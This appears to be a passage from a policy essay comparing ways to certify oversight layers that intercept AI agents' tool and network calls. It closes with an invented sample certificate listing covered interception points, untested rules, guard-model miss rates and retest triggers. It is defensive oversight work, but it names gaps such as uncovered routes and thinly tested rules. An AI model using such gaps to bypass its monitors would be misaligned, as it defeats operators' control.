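The maker of an oversight layer has the most skill and the best access. It can read all the code, run the tests after every change and fix a failure the same day. Makers find faults that nobody else would, as Shaw did in Oathpost. But a maker gains from a good result, and Microsoft's assessment shows how a headline can omit the qualifications in a detailed document. Makers also tend to leave responsibility with the customer, as Microsoft does when it tells organisations to carry out their own compliance assessments with qualified auditors. A maker's test results are worth having if outsiders can rerun the tests.

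A standards community can own the tests and the public register. The Model Context Protocol project shows that this can work, with published results, recorded reasons and a way to downgrade a product. Such a community costs little and can correct a faulty test quickly. But its members often work for the companies whose products they judge, and volunteers can't inspect the private network of a company that runs an agent. A working group would also be unlikely to compensate a buyer who relied on a wrong grade.

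Paid private auditors can get that access by contract. Brown (2026) argues for using them in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*. In Brown's view, a company that says it has a guardrail has described its design, but still needs evidence that the guardrail works, under which conditions and how reliably. Getting that evidence requires someone to define the required behaviour precisely, establish what inputs the system will receive and test it, including with attacks. The results should make sense to a person with no stake in them. Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that sells such testing, and admits to a bias. The argument is still sound, particularly for guard models, because nobody can determine their error rates from the design alone.

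Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the supplier usually chooses and pays them, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. They may also lack the right skills. Three national bodies have accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, and BSI audits operational controls for AIUC-1. But checking a company's procedures takes different skills from finding a second route to the network that avoids the interception point. A scheme for oversight layers would need to test its auditors on systems with known faults before accrediting them.

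An insurer is the only candidate that routinely pays when things go wrong. It also sees claims from many customers, so over time it could learn which failures are expensive, which few others will know. But an insurer cares about losses that lead to claims. If the research assistant leaks a client's plans and the client never finds out, the insurer loses nothing. An insurer can also charge more to cover a weak product instead of requiring a fix. AIUC's founders are right that insurance creates an incentive for care, and Zeltser is right that selling it conflicts with writing the standard and running the tests. An insurer that relied on someone else's certificate would keep the incentive and avoid most of the conflict.

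A public laboratory would be the most independent of suppliers, and NIST has validated cryptography for three decades. The main objection is that it would be slow, as the long wait for cryptographic module certificates suggests. An automated server like the one NIST uses for algorithm tests would avoid much of that delay, but it couldn't check whether a customer's agent can bypass the layer. A public laboratory would also need government support, and the White House currently prefers voluntary commitments.

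In the best arrangement, a standards community would maintain the tests and the register, and makers would run the tests on every release. Each installation would have an auditor assigned through the register and paid from a common fund, so that the supplier could not choose a lenient one. A public laboratory would supply fresh test inputs and repeat a random sample of the audits. Insurers could offer better terms to operators with a current certificate. This would cost more than Microsoft's list, so it makes sense only for agents that can do serious damage. For the rest, public tests that anyone can rerun are probably enough.

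### A certificate for the filing-search assistant

The research assistant's operator needs a certificate for the installation, because a certificate for Oathpost alone would not show whether every search passes through it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, because a vague scope usually means the certificate doesn't apply to what they use.

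The example below is invented, except for the case counts, which Shaw obtained. It assumes the operator uses Oathpost's tool gateway and network proxy, and a guard model to check outgoing emails.

| Item | What the certificate would state |
|---|---|
| Versions | Hashes of the decision point, both front ends and the policy; the compiler; the versions of the agent's model and the guard model |
| Configuration | Enforce mode, failing closed at both interception points |
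| Interception points covered | Tool gateway and network proxy; the auditor traced every route from the agent to its tools and the network on a stated date |
| Outside the scope | The administrators' console, which can reach the same data without a check |
| Cases run | Gateway: 345 of 1,540. Proxy: 1,173 of 1,540. No differences from the baseline |
| Cases not run | Gateway: 317 that the product can't carry and 878 that the test set-up didn't support. Proxy: 367 that the product can't carry |
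| Rules with little or no evidence | Permitted destinations at the gateway (3 of 859 cases ran); delegation at both points (8 of 336) |
| Guard model's errors | Missed 2 of 124 emails that disclosed confidential information, so the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence; blocked 6 of 500 harmless emails |
| Audit record | One decision event for each call; an outside store receives the latest fingerprint every minute |
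| Not assessed | Whether the policy covers every serious harm; harmful series of permitted calls |
| Auditor | Who chose it, who paid it, and what other business it does with the supplier |
| Expiry | 12 months, or earlier if a change listed below goes untested |

The rows on missing cases matter most because without them, the gateway and the proxy would have the same clean result, even though the laboratory tested 22% of the cases at one and 76% at the other.

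A yearly audit is too slow for software that changes every week, and so is a quarterly retest. The certificate should therefore say which changes require new tests:

- **An edit to the policy:** the operator reruns the rule tests before the edit takes effect, and the register records the new hash.
- **A new tool or network connection:** the auditor traces the new route and checks that a forbidden call on it doesn't run.
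- **A new build of the oversight layer:** the supplier reruns the whole automated suite, even if only the compiler has changed.
- **A new guard model, prompt or threshold:** the auditor measures both error rates again with emails that nobody has used before.
- **A security patch:** the operator installs it immediately, and the certificate stays valid for 14 days while the tests run.
- **A forbidden action that got through:** the register suspends the certificate until the auditor has found the cause.

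The rule for patches means the operator doesn't have to choose between a certified version and a safe one. Most of the other retests can run automatically, but tracing routes requires someone who knows the network. An operator that frequently adds tools will have to pay for that work each time.
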